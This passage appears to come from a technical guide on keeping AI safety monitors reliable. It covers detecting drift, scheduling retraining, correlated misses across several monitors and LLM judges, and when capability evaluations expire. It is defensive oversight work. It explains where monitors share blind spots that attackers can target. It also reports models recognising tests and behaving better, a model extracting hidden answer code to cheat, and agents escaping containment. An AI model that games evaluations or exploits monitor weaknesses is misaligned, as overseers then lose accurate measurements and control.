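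Their simulations used a tolerance of five percentage points. That suits an ordinary classifier that is wrong 15% of the time, but the chat monitor would have to miss more than 7% of demands before the test could raise an alarm. A relative tolerance, such as a doubling of the launch rate, makes more sense for a low miss rate. The average since launch is also slow to react. If the monitor misses 2% of demands for a year and then 5% for three months, the average is only 2.6%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) still uses this test as its benchmark.

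Prinster and colleagues argue that tests which track errors in this way tend to detect harm more slowly than martingales do. But older martingale tests, as Podkopaev and Ramdas had complained, raised an alarm at any change in the data. WATCH uses two martingales, one that tracks only the inputs and another that also measures how well the predictions match the labels. When the inputs change mildly, the software gives more weight to older cases that resemble the new ones, to avoid an unnecessary alarm. If the second martingale grows despite this adjustment, the new inputs are too different for it to work. If the second martingale grows while the inputs look stable, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed, as it would after a change in the rules on what users may ask.

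This diagnosis would help a developer choose between retraining and relabelling, but the developer would still need labels. The theory also depends on the reweighting being correct, and Prinster and colleagues had to add a key assumption missing from earlier versions of the paper.

An alarm is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it, and participants in the NIST workshops also found it unclear what to do next. The developer of the chat service could first check the connections and the threshold, which takes an hour, and then rerun the launch attacks. If the monitor still catches them, the decline probably comes from new attacks, and the next step is to collect and label some.

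### What kind of repair retraining is

A minimal repair gets the equipment working again but leaves its hazard where it was just before the failure. A partial repair falls between a minimal repair and a renewal, and engineers often describe it by an effective age between zero and the true age.

The difference is large if the hazard rises with age. One example is a monitor that follows the Weibull model from the discussion of test intervals, with k = 2 and η = 24 months, and fails at 12 months.

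| Repair | Effective age afterwards | Chance of another failure within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 0 months | 22% |
| Partial repair that halves the age | 6 months | 39% |
| Minimal repair | 12 months | 53% |

Reconnecting a forgotten route is a minimal repair because it leaves every other weakness in place. Retraining is harder to classify because it may return the miss rate on known attacks to its earlier level without undoing what attackers have learned.

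Failure records can help distinguish renewals from minimal repairs. If each repair is a renewal, the gaps between failures should have about the same average length. With minimal repairs in this example, the expected number of failures rises from 0.25 in the first year to 0.75 in the second and 1.25 in the third. One monitor will have too few failures to tell which kind of repair is happening, but records from 20 similar monitors might be enough.

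### When retraining pays for itself

Retraining too early wastes money, but retraining too late lets more attacks through. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) treats this as a choice, for each batch of data, between keeping the model and retraining it. Keeping it has a staleness cost, such as the expected number of mistakes. Retraining takes time and money, which are converted to the same units. The best strategy is the sequence of choices with the lowest total cost.

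For the chat monitor, suppose the miss rate rises by 5.3 percentage points over nine months, as Piet and colleagues measured for their frozen detector. The service then misses an extra 3.5 demands a month after one month, 7 after two, and so on. At $340 for each missed demand, the figure used for test intervals, the monthly loss grows by a = $1,200 each month. If retraining costs K = $10,000 and restores the launch rate, the average monthly cost with retraining every T months is

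K/T + aT/2.

This has the same form as the cost of scheduled tests, so the best interval is √(2K/a), or 4.1 months, at a cost of about $4,900 a month. At that point, the loss from staleness since the last retraining equals K, the cost of retraining. A developer can therefore retrain whenever the accumulated loss reaches K, instead of fixing a date. This rule is optimal only if the decline is steady, but it is still sensible if the decline is faster or slower than expected.

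*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* sets the staleness cost to zero immediately after retraining, so it assumes a renewal. If retraining removes only half of the accumulated rise in the miss rate, the best interval shortens to 2.4 months and the cost rises to $8,500 a month. A developer who still retrained every 4.1 months would pay $9,800 a month, twice what they had planned.

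*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol et al., 2025) bases the decision to retrain on a forecast of performance instead of an estimate of the current model's performance on new data. This suits services where retraining takes weeks to prepare. But a forecast needs a history of measured performance, and a new safety monitor has hardly any. A developer with two or three measurements would do better to retrain on a fixed schedule, keep a CUSUM chart for sudden changes, and start forecasting after several retrainings.

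All these rules depend on an accurate estimate of the miss rate. If that estimate comes from planted launch attacks, the estimated loss may stay at zero while real attackers get through, and the rules will then never trigger retraining.

### Retraining that makes the monitor worse

Retraining can teach a monitor to repeat its own mistakes. Suppose the new attack from earlier spreads to a quarter of all demands, or 150 a month, and the monitor still misses 90% of them. Reviewers check only the flagged messages, and the developer labels everything else as harmless. A training set built from one month of this data would contain 15 correctly labelled examples of the attack and 135 labelled as harmless. A monitor retrained on it may miss even the attacks that the old one caught.

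Better training software won't correct this, because the labels are wrong. Self-labelling worked well for Piet and colleagues only when their detector started with a month of data instead of a week. A developer can limit the damage by excluding unflagged messages with high scores from the training set until somebody has checked them. They should also search old traffic for every newly discovered attack and correct the labels on any matches before retraining.

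A repair can cause new failures even when engineers understand the original problem. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in another calculation, which sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could therefore work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers began to undo the change on 4 September, about ten days after making it.

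The same thing could happen to a safety monitor if a developer retrained the classifier and then deleted an old keyword filter that seemed redundant. It would be safer to keep the filter running for a few months, record any requests that only it catches, and remove it if there are none. Each repair should also be tested on the attacks that the old monitor caught, as well as those that prompted the repair. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of one attack to their detector, it became worse at detecting the others.

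### How far old evidence counts for the replacement

After retraining, the developer has a new monitor with no track record. Repeating the full launch test is the safest option but can be slow, and a developer with good reason to think the new monitor is better will want to make some use of the old one's results.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how far this is justified. They ask the assessor for a probability c that the replacement is no worse than the old system, and for some beliefs about the old system's miss rate. They then find the highest expected miss rate consistent with those beliefs and the new test results, as in conservative Bayesian inference for launch tests.

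Suppose the old chat monitor's miss rate is known to be 2% and the developer is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new monitor has a 90% chance of being exactly as good as the old one and a 10% chance of missing everything. Its expected miss rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 10% = 11.8%. A few independent, representative demands are enough to rule out a monitor that misses everything.

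| Demands caught without a miss | Worst expected miss rate, 90% sure | Worst expected miss rate, 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8% | 51% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 2.5% |

The old evidence therefore saves a lot of testing if the developer only wants to claim that the new monitor is about as good as the old one. The worst-case figure never falls below 2%, however many tests the new monitor passes, because "no worse" includes "exactly as good". To claim an improvement, the developer needs either a stronger argument about how good the old monitor might have been or a full launch test of the new one.

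Using the old system's evidence cautiously can even require more testing than ignoring it. In one example, Littlewood and colleagues assume 90% confidence that the replacement is no worse than the old system, and a full probability distribution for the old system's failure rate. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the worst expected failure probability is 0.0114%. A classical test that ignores the old system supports the same figure at 99% confidence after 40,394 failure-free demands. If the replacement is certain to be no worse, 100,000 demands support a claim that would take 175,000 in a classical test. The comparison isn't exact, since one method gives an expected value and the other a confidence bound, but it shows how much the result depends on c.

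Littlewood and colleagues prove that, even when a replacement monitor is certainly no worse than the old one, it is too optimistic to start from the beliefs about the old monitor and update them with the replacement's test results. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 75% chance that the old monitor misses 0.2% of demands and a 25% chance that it misses 10%. A monitor that misses 10% would almost never pass 149 tests, so if the developer applies these beliefs to the replacement and it passes all 149, its expected miss rate is 0.2%. But the replacement may have improved the bad case from 10% to 1%. A monitor that misses 1% has a 22% chance of passing all 149 tests, so the passes are weaker evidence against the bad case. The expected miss rate is then 0.27%, even though the replacement is at least as good as the old monitor in both cases.

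The value of c should depend on the kind of change. For a bug fix, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious choice, because programmers improve software more often than they make it worse. Adding a check without changing anything else justifies more confidence, though not certainty, since the new check may contain a design fault. By the same reasoning, c should be higher for a new filter that can only add flags than for retraining the whole classifier, which can change the result for any message.

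Their calculation also assumes that the replacement does the same job in the same environment. They note that the mathematics also applies to an old system in a new environment believed to be no harsher, and cite the Ariane V rocket as a case where that belief was wrong. Engineers reused a navigation unit from Ariane IV, but Ariane V's flight conditions were harsher for it. When a monitor is retrained, both the system and its environment have usually changed, because attackers have had months to learn since the old monitor's launch test. The developer should therefore measure the old and new monitors on the same recent attacks before relying on the old 2%.

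## Calculating the joint reliability of several monitors

A second monitor can catch what the first one misses. Suppose the chat service runs two monitors that each miss 5% of demands, and a flag from either one blocks the answer. If their misses are independent, both monitors miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of demands, so the service misses 1.5 demands a month instead of 30.

This calculation leaves out false alarms, which add up across the two monitors. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 0.1%, the developer has to set each monitor's rate to about 0.05%. On the bell-curve model, the stricter thresholds raise each monitor's miss rate from 5% to 7.4% and the joint miss rate from 0.25% to 0.55%. The increase is smaller if the monitors tend to flag the same harmless messages. Assuming that the monitors are independent usually causes a larger error than leaving out false alarms.

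### Common causes and hard demands

In the beta-factor model, a share β of each monitor's misses comes from a cause that defeats both monitors at once, and the other misses are independent. For example, the service might pass shortened text to both. If β is 10%, the shared cause defeats both monitors on 0.5% of demands. Each monitor misses about 4.5% of the rest, so

joint miss rate = 0.5% + 99.5% × (4.5%)² ≈ 0.7%,

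or about four demands a month. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply this model to three AI agents that vote, and add the chance that the voting software itself fails. Extra agents can't bring the failure rate below that chance. Monitors have the same weakness wherever they share the software that turns flags into blocks. The setting that switched off blocking and logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms would presumably have made a second classifier useless too.

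Monitors can also miss the same demands without any shared fault, simply because some demands are hard. Eckhardt and Lee described this in 1985 for separately written programs. Let θ(x) be the probability that a monitor built in a certain way misses demand x. Two monitors built separately in that way both miss x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all demands, this gives

joint miss rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

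Suppose each monitor has a 41% chance of missing a demand in the hardest tenth and a 1% chance of missing any other. Each monitor still misses 5% of demands overall, but the variance of the miss probability across demands is 1.44%, so both monitors miss 0.25% + 1.44%, or about 1.7%, of demands, which is ten a month. When one monitor misses a demand, the demand has an 82% chance of being a hard one, so the other monitor has a 34% chance of missing it too, instead of 5%. A variance can't be negative, so in this model a pair never does better than it would if the monitors' misses were independent.

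| Number of monitors | Independent misses | 10% common cause | Hard demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 0.51% | 0.69% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.50% | 0.12% |

If the monitors' failures have a common cause, a third monitor helps a little and further ones hardly help at all. If the failures come from hard demands, each extra monitor still has a 59% chance of catching a hard demand that the others missed. A developer who has measured only one pair can't tell which column applies to the next monitor. Both problems can occur together, and if there are some demands that every monitor always misses, the values in the last column also stop falling.

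### Monitors that find different demands hard

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs built by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and

joint miss rate = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the demands that are hard for one monitor tend to be easy for the other, the pair misses fewer demands than it would if the monitors failed independently. In the example, if a different tenth of demands is hard for monitor B, each monitor still misses 5%, but the pair misses only 0.09%, about a nineteenth of the rate when they share the hard demands.

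The pair does better than two independent monitors would only if less than a tenth of the demands that are hard for A are also hard for B. A tenth is the overlap that chance alone would produce. If the overlap is half, the pair misses 0.89%.

Diversity matters even more if attackers can choose their demands. If the monitors share their hard demands and attackers send only those, the pair misses 17% of them, or 101 a month. If the monitors have separate hard demands, attackers do best by sending demands that are hard for one monitor, and the pair misses 0.41%, or between two and three a month. A probe that reads activations and a reviewing model that reads actions are plausible candidates for such a pair because they use different evidence, but the developer has to measure whether their hard demands differ.

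### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers relied on redundant programs failing independently long before anyone built AI monitors. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and each version went through a million tests (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*).

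The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level, but limited the conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed" (quoted by Ganssle).

They presented the result in 1985 and published the full paper in January 1986. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused their critics of describing their work inaccurately. Knight and Leveson were testing a general assumption, so one clear counterexample is enough to show that separate development doesn't guarantee independence. The degree of dependence they found may not recur with other programmers or a different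 specification. A second version can still help, since a pair can fail together more often than independence would predict but less often than either program fails alone.

A developer can't establish by testing whether very good monitors fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. If two monitors each missed one demand in a thousand, independence would imply one joint miss in a million. Confirming that rate would take about three million demands without a joint miss.

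Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program, now that language models can write them cheaply. The old question of whether versions make the same mistakes therefore applies to the models as well as to the programs they write.

### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%) and 42% on another (random guessing would give 13%). More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et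 al., 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It also found that model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, which is a reason not to choose a reviewer very similar to the model it watches.

These agreement rates can't be converted into a joint miss rate. A monitor can only miss a demand by not flagging it, so two monitors that both miss a demand always agree on it. The developer needs to know how often both miss the same demand. Total agreement is also a poor guide to this. Two independent monitors that each miss 5% of demands give the same result on 90.5% of them. With the shared hard demands described above, they give the same result on 93.4%, although the number of demands that both miss is almost seven times as high.

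In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured joint errors directly. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

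Kohli tested whether the models made the same errors because some pairs were hard for everyone. Difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed, accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. What is hard for models may therefore not look hard to people. Part of the correlation could also come from the labels, since several models may give the same answer, one that is defensible but that most annotators rejected.

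Using different models for the monitors makes their errors less correlated, but by how much varies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for judges using different models.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) found the strongest dependence between failures. The study ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another, and scored both agents with fixed rules. When both agents used the same model, one failed on 39.4% of tasks and the other on 37.2%. If these failures were independent, the agents would have failed together on 14.6% of tasks, but they did so on 36.3%. With models from different vendors, they failed together on 33.1% of tasks, compared with the 14.0% expected under independence.

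Bad work passed on in a handoff can explain at most part of the dependence between agents' failures, because the dependence also appeared when agents worked separately on the same task. Replacing the second copy of a model with a different model reduced the dependence in all three arrangements the researchers tried, but choosing the replacement from another vendor brought no consistent further reduction. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more in their errors, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. OpenAI's use of older models as extra monitors may therefore provide nearly as much diversity as buying a monitor from a competitor.

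The table applies these measurements to two monitors that each miss 5% of demands. It keeps the correlation fixed for the judges and the odds ratio fixed for the agents. The odds ratio is the odds that one fails when the other fails, divided by the odds that it fails when the other doesn't.

| Source of the dependence | Joint miss rate | Missed demands a month |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.25% | 1.5 |
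| Different judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 1.4% | 8 |
| Nine-judge panel, Kohli | 2.1% | 13 |
| Agents from different vendors, Bhardwaj and colleagues | 3.3% | 20 |
| Agents with the same model, Bhardwaj and colleagues | 4.3% | 26 |

None of these studies tested safety monitors, and the judges and agents were wrong at least about a third of the time. Dependence might be weaker when errors are rare, although one smaller comparison suggests otherwise. In it, an agent running a Grok model failed on only 1.7% of tasks and its partner on 5.9%, and the published figures imply that the partner failed every time the Grok agent did. Here too, one agent handed its work to the other, so errors passed along in the handoff could explain much of the overlap.

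In a small study with the opposite result, Tunctürk and colleagues had three models extract hazard statements from pages about chemicals. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote on the harder pages would have failed between 4.4% and 6.9% of the time, but it failed in only one run of 70. The study used just nine substances, and one of them caused all the middle model's failures, so this is weak evidence that different models fail together less often than they would by chance.

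Several of these studies found that a majority vote was no better than the best single model. That is a reason to avoid majority voting among monitors, but not to avoid adding a second monitor. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Someone who needs an answer can't use that last figure because they don't know which model to believe, but a developer of monitors can benefit from it by acting on a flag from any monitor, if they accept every monitor's false alarms.

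### Testing monitors at different times

Two monitors can also stop working altogether. Let each have a constant rate of total failure λ, and let the developer test both every τ months. If total failures are independent, the probability that both monitors are down at time t after the test is about (λt)². The average over the interval is

joint unavailability ≈ λ²τ²/3.

Multiplying the two monitors' average unavailabilities, λτ/2 each, gives λ²τ²/4, which is a quarter too low. This is because both monitors are most likely to be down at the same time, late in the interval, when neither has been tested recently.

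The developer can reduce the overlap by testing the second monitor halfway between tests of the first. One monitor's time since its last test then runs from 0 to τ/2 while the other's runs from τ/2 to τ. The average of λ²t(t + τ/2), for t from 0 to τ/2, is

joint unavailability ≈ 5λ²τ²/24,

which is three-eighths lower for the same number of tests. The table uses monthly tests and one total failure per 24 months for each monitor.

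| Causes of total failure | Tested together | Tested half a month apart |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.058% | 0.036% |
| 10% of failures disable both monitors | 0.26% | 0.13% |

Shared causes account for most of the second row, even though they are behind only a tenth of each monitor's failures. Staggering the tests halves their effect because a test of either monitor can reveal a shared cause, which then stays hidden for an average of a quarter of a month instead of half a month. This works only if a tester who finds one monitor down checks the other immediately. On the chat service, the second row corresponds to 1.5 extra missed demands a month with simultaneous tests and 0.8 with staggered ones.

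Testing the monitors on separate dates also makes it less likely that one engineer will forget to restore both after testing. Tests after a release should still cover both monitors at once.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is justified. They consider a complex channel A, which will certainly fail sometimes, and a channel B so simple that it may have no faults at all. Instead of asking how often B fails, the assessor estimates the probability that B is imperfect. Then

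probability that both fail on a demand ≤ A's failure probability × probability that B is imperfect.

We can multiply the two probabilities because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on the demand. A hard demand can make A more likely to fail, but it can't put a fault into B. The pair never fails if B is perfect, and we assume conservatively that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If A is a monitor that misses 5% of demands and B is a simple channel with a 10% chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most 0.5%.

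That 0.5% is an average over two outcomes. The chat service would have a 90% chance of no joint misses and a 10% chance of up to 30 a month while the fault remains. The assessor must also allow for doubts that affect both estimates, such as whether the shared definition of a demand is correct.

A classifier, probe or reviewing model can't fill the role of B. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that assurance at this level requires a near-complete understanding of how a component works. Nobody has that understanding of machine-learning components, because training shapes their behaviour by experiment and their internal operation is opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarding AI components with simpler systems, ending in conventionally engineered ones, but admit that many guards need AI to perceive what is going on.

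A content monitor can follow its specification perfectly and still miss attacks. For example, attackers can evade a filter for a fixed list of phrases by using other words. For Littlewood and Rushby's argument, "perfect" therefore has to mean that the channel never misses a demand, not that it has no bugs.

Perfect reliability is more achievable for monitors of actions. An agent's service could refuse every network connection to an address outside a short approved list, and engineers could check that rule completely. Pan and colleagues recommend sending actions through an independent gate that the agent can't disable or alter, and that applies fixed rules to clearly prohibited actions. They also mention evaluations in which agents got around nominal containment, so a claim that a monitor is perfect has to cover every route out of the system as well as the rule.

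Even a perfect rule helps only with the demands it covers. Suppose 40% of an agent's unauthorised actions are network connections, a reviewing model misses 5% of all unauthorised actions, and the network rule has a 10% chance of being imperfect. The joint miss rate is at most 0.4 × 10% × 5% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.2%, and 3 percentage points of that come from actions the rule doesn't cover.

### Estimating the joint miss rate from paired tests

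For all other pairs of monitors, the developer needs to measure joint misses:

1. Collect demands as for a launch test, and note which ones are variants of the same original.
2. Send every demand to both monitors, using their normal thresholds and the live path.
3. Record both results for each demand, and count how many demands both monitors missed, only one missed, and neither missed.
4. Divide the joint misses by the number of demands, and calculate an upper bound as for a single monitor.
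5. Compare the result with the product of the two separate miss rates.
6. Repeat the counts for each kind of attack.

Here is an invented result for 1,000 attacks.

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| A catches | 33 | 917 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The estimated joint miss rate is 1.7%, with a 95% upper bound of about 2.5%, so the chat service should expect ten missed demands a month and plan for 15. The test had 17 joint misses, whereas two or three would be expected if the monitors missed attacks independently. Harmless messages need a separate table, because monitors that miss the same attacks don't necessarily raise the same false alarms. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) likewise calculates the dependence between two judges separately for each correct answer.

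As in a launch test, similar cases make the estimate look more precise than it is. Tunctürk and colleagues ran each of their nine substances ten times and at first treated every run as a separate case. This put the vote's failure rate between 3.6% and 6.2%. When they counted each substance once, the range widened to 4.8% to 41%, and they could no longer tell whether the vote was worse than the best single model.

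Splitting the results by kind of attack can show where the joint misses come from. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attacks were disguised, and each monitor missed 41 of these and 9 of the 900 plain ones. If misses were independent within each kind, the monitors would jointly miss 0.41 × 0.41 × 100 ≈ 17 disguised attacks and almost no plain ones. The test found 17 joint misses, so the disguise explains all the dependence. The developer can then also predict how the joint miss rate will change if attackers change their habits. For example, if disguised attacks rise from 10% to 25% of demands, it will rise to 4.2%, or 25 misses a month. Kohli's results suggest that the kind of attack will rarely explain real joint misses so completely. Where some remain unexplained, reading them one by one may reveal a shared fault, such as text that never reached either monitor.

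With three or more monitors, the developer should count the demands that all of them miss, because results for pairs don't determine that number. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three components that each succeed 60% of the time, where any two both succeed 46.5% of the time. All three could succeed together between 33% and 46.5% of the time. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairs gives 39%. In simulations where the true figure was 33%, the model's lower confidence bound should have been below that figure in 95% of trials. It was below in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000, because more data brought the bound closer to the wrong value.

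Paired results also help in choosing a second monitor. Suppose monitor C misses 15% of all attacks, three times as many as B. However, it catches 42 of the 50 attacks that A missed, while B catches only 33. Together, A and C miss 0.8% of attacks, less than half as many as A and B. If C raises no more false alarms than B, it is the better monitor to pair with A, although it would be worse on its own. Fifty cases are barely enough to show that C catches more of A's misses than B does, so the developer should collect more of them before replacing B.

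## Deciding when an evaluation result has expired

The chat service's developer relies on monitors and on evaluations of the model, such as a test in which the model failed to carry out a serious cyberattack. The test's result expires when it no longer supports the decision based on it.

### How results go out of date

| Cause | How it shows | Likely error in the old result |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its tools or its users' access changed | A new version or feature in the release records | Ability too low |
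| Better prompting or software draws out more ability | The same model scores higher in a new set-up | Ability too low |
| Test items leaked into training | The model reproduces answers, or solves tasks that should be nearly impossible | Ability too high |
| Scores approached the ceiling | Error margins widen, and strong models get similar scores | Only a minimum |
| Items were faulty | Strong models keep failing the same items | Either direction |
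| The model recognises the test | Its reasoning mentions being tested | Behaviour too good |

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model. It depends partly on the harness, the software that feeds tasks to the model and manages its tools. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the neutral harness and 99.9% with a specialised one. An old result can therefore far understate what a model can do once somebody writes a better harness, even if the model hasn't changed.

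Leaks and faulty items often occur together. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, each checked by three experts in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that one of its older models didn't solve consistently. About 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults, most often tests that reject correct solutions. If models could pass those 82 only by having seen the answers, the highest possible score without leaks would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Every leading model in the audit could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

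OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If only 70% are sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks, such as those whose tests accept an incomplete fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

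Leaked test items do more harm in some evaluations than in others. In a test of dangerous ability, they make the model look more capable than it is, which may cause a false alarm, but in a test of good behaviour they can make it look safer than it is.

An evaluation can become unreliable as models approach the limit of what its tasks can measure, as happened with METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95%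 interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR has since extended the test in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The 16-hour notice therefore applies to results from the older suite, not to the current limit of measurement.

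Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. If a model misbehaved in 10% of cases when it didn't recognise a test, and never when it did, its measured misbehaviour rate would fall from 9.8% to 7.9% as awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model would seem to have improved by about a fifth, though its behaviour in real use hadn't changed. Counts of evaluation awareness based on written reasoning may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

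Cheating causes a similar problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had for any public model on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating, so it can't be compared with an older result unless the same rules applied to both.

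### A simple expiry date

Let m be the safety margin, which is the level of ability that would change the decision divided by the measured level. If ability doubles every d months, it reaches the critical level after d × log₂(m) months. The developer has to start retesting before then, early enough to finish the test and act on it. If this takes r months,

useful life = d × log₂(m) − r.

A fourfold margin is two doublings. In the table, r is six weeks, which allows two weeks to retest and a month to respond. METR says its evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks. The last column covers the case where the model could already do twice as much as the test showed, which uses up one of the two doublings.

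| Doubling time | Fourfold margin lasts | Less time to retest and respond | With an undetected twofold gap in elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 12.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 6.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 5.7 months | 2.1 months |
| 89 days | 5.8 months | 4.3 months | 1.4 months |

The seven-month figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon and covered models released since 2019. Several estimates from 2026 are close to four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. The 89-day figure is METR's from January 2026, for models released since 2024.

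These doubling times compare successive models, so the formula suits a claim about all of a developer's models, such as "none of our models can do this". A claim about one unchanged model goes out of date when people find better ways to use it, connect it to new tools or discover a fault in the test. A trend across models doesn't predict when those events will happen.

The margin is often less certain than the doubling time. Suppose a developer had decided that a 48-hour time horizon would be dangerous, and then measured Claude Opus 4.6. The best estimate of 12 hours gives a fourfold margin, which lasts eight months at a four-month doubling time. At the lower end of the interval, the margin would last almost 13 months. At the upper end, 66 hours, the model would already be past the limit, so the result would have expired before the test. A cautious developer would therefore calculate the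 margin from the upper end.

Some errors make a result seem to expire too early. In March 2026, METR estimated that correcting for noise in its task lengths might reduce the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any value from 0% to 60%. A 30% reduction would add two months to the life of the result. Applying a margin from one kind of work to another would be a larger mistake. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a difference of five to seven doublings.

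### Why growth may not be smooth

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time has already fallen from about seven months to about four. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argued that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. METR's November update shows no slowdown so far. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

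Ability also grows in steps, because developers release models one at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. A fourfold margin would cover one such 2.4-fold increase but not two, which would multiply the horizon by about 5.8. A developer who expects steps like this should check the remaining margin before each release, even if the calculated expiry date is months away.

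Whether a recent gain was a single jump or a lasting acceleration also affects how long the next evaluation result will stay valid. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November study of Anthropic found that scores on the company's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that one jump with Claude Mythos could explain the scores if only public models are counted, but that the newer internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

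If the only change was a one-time jump, the old doubling time still applies afterwards, but if growth has sped up, every later result expires sooner. For example, if the old doubling time was four months and horizons rise in step with the index, a fourfold margin would last 4.9 months at 1.63 times the old speed and 4.2 months at 1.9 times.

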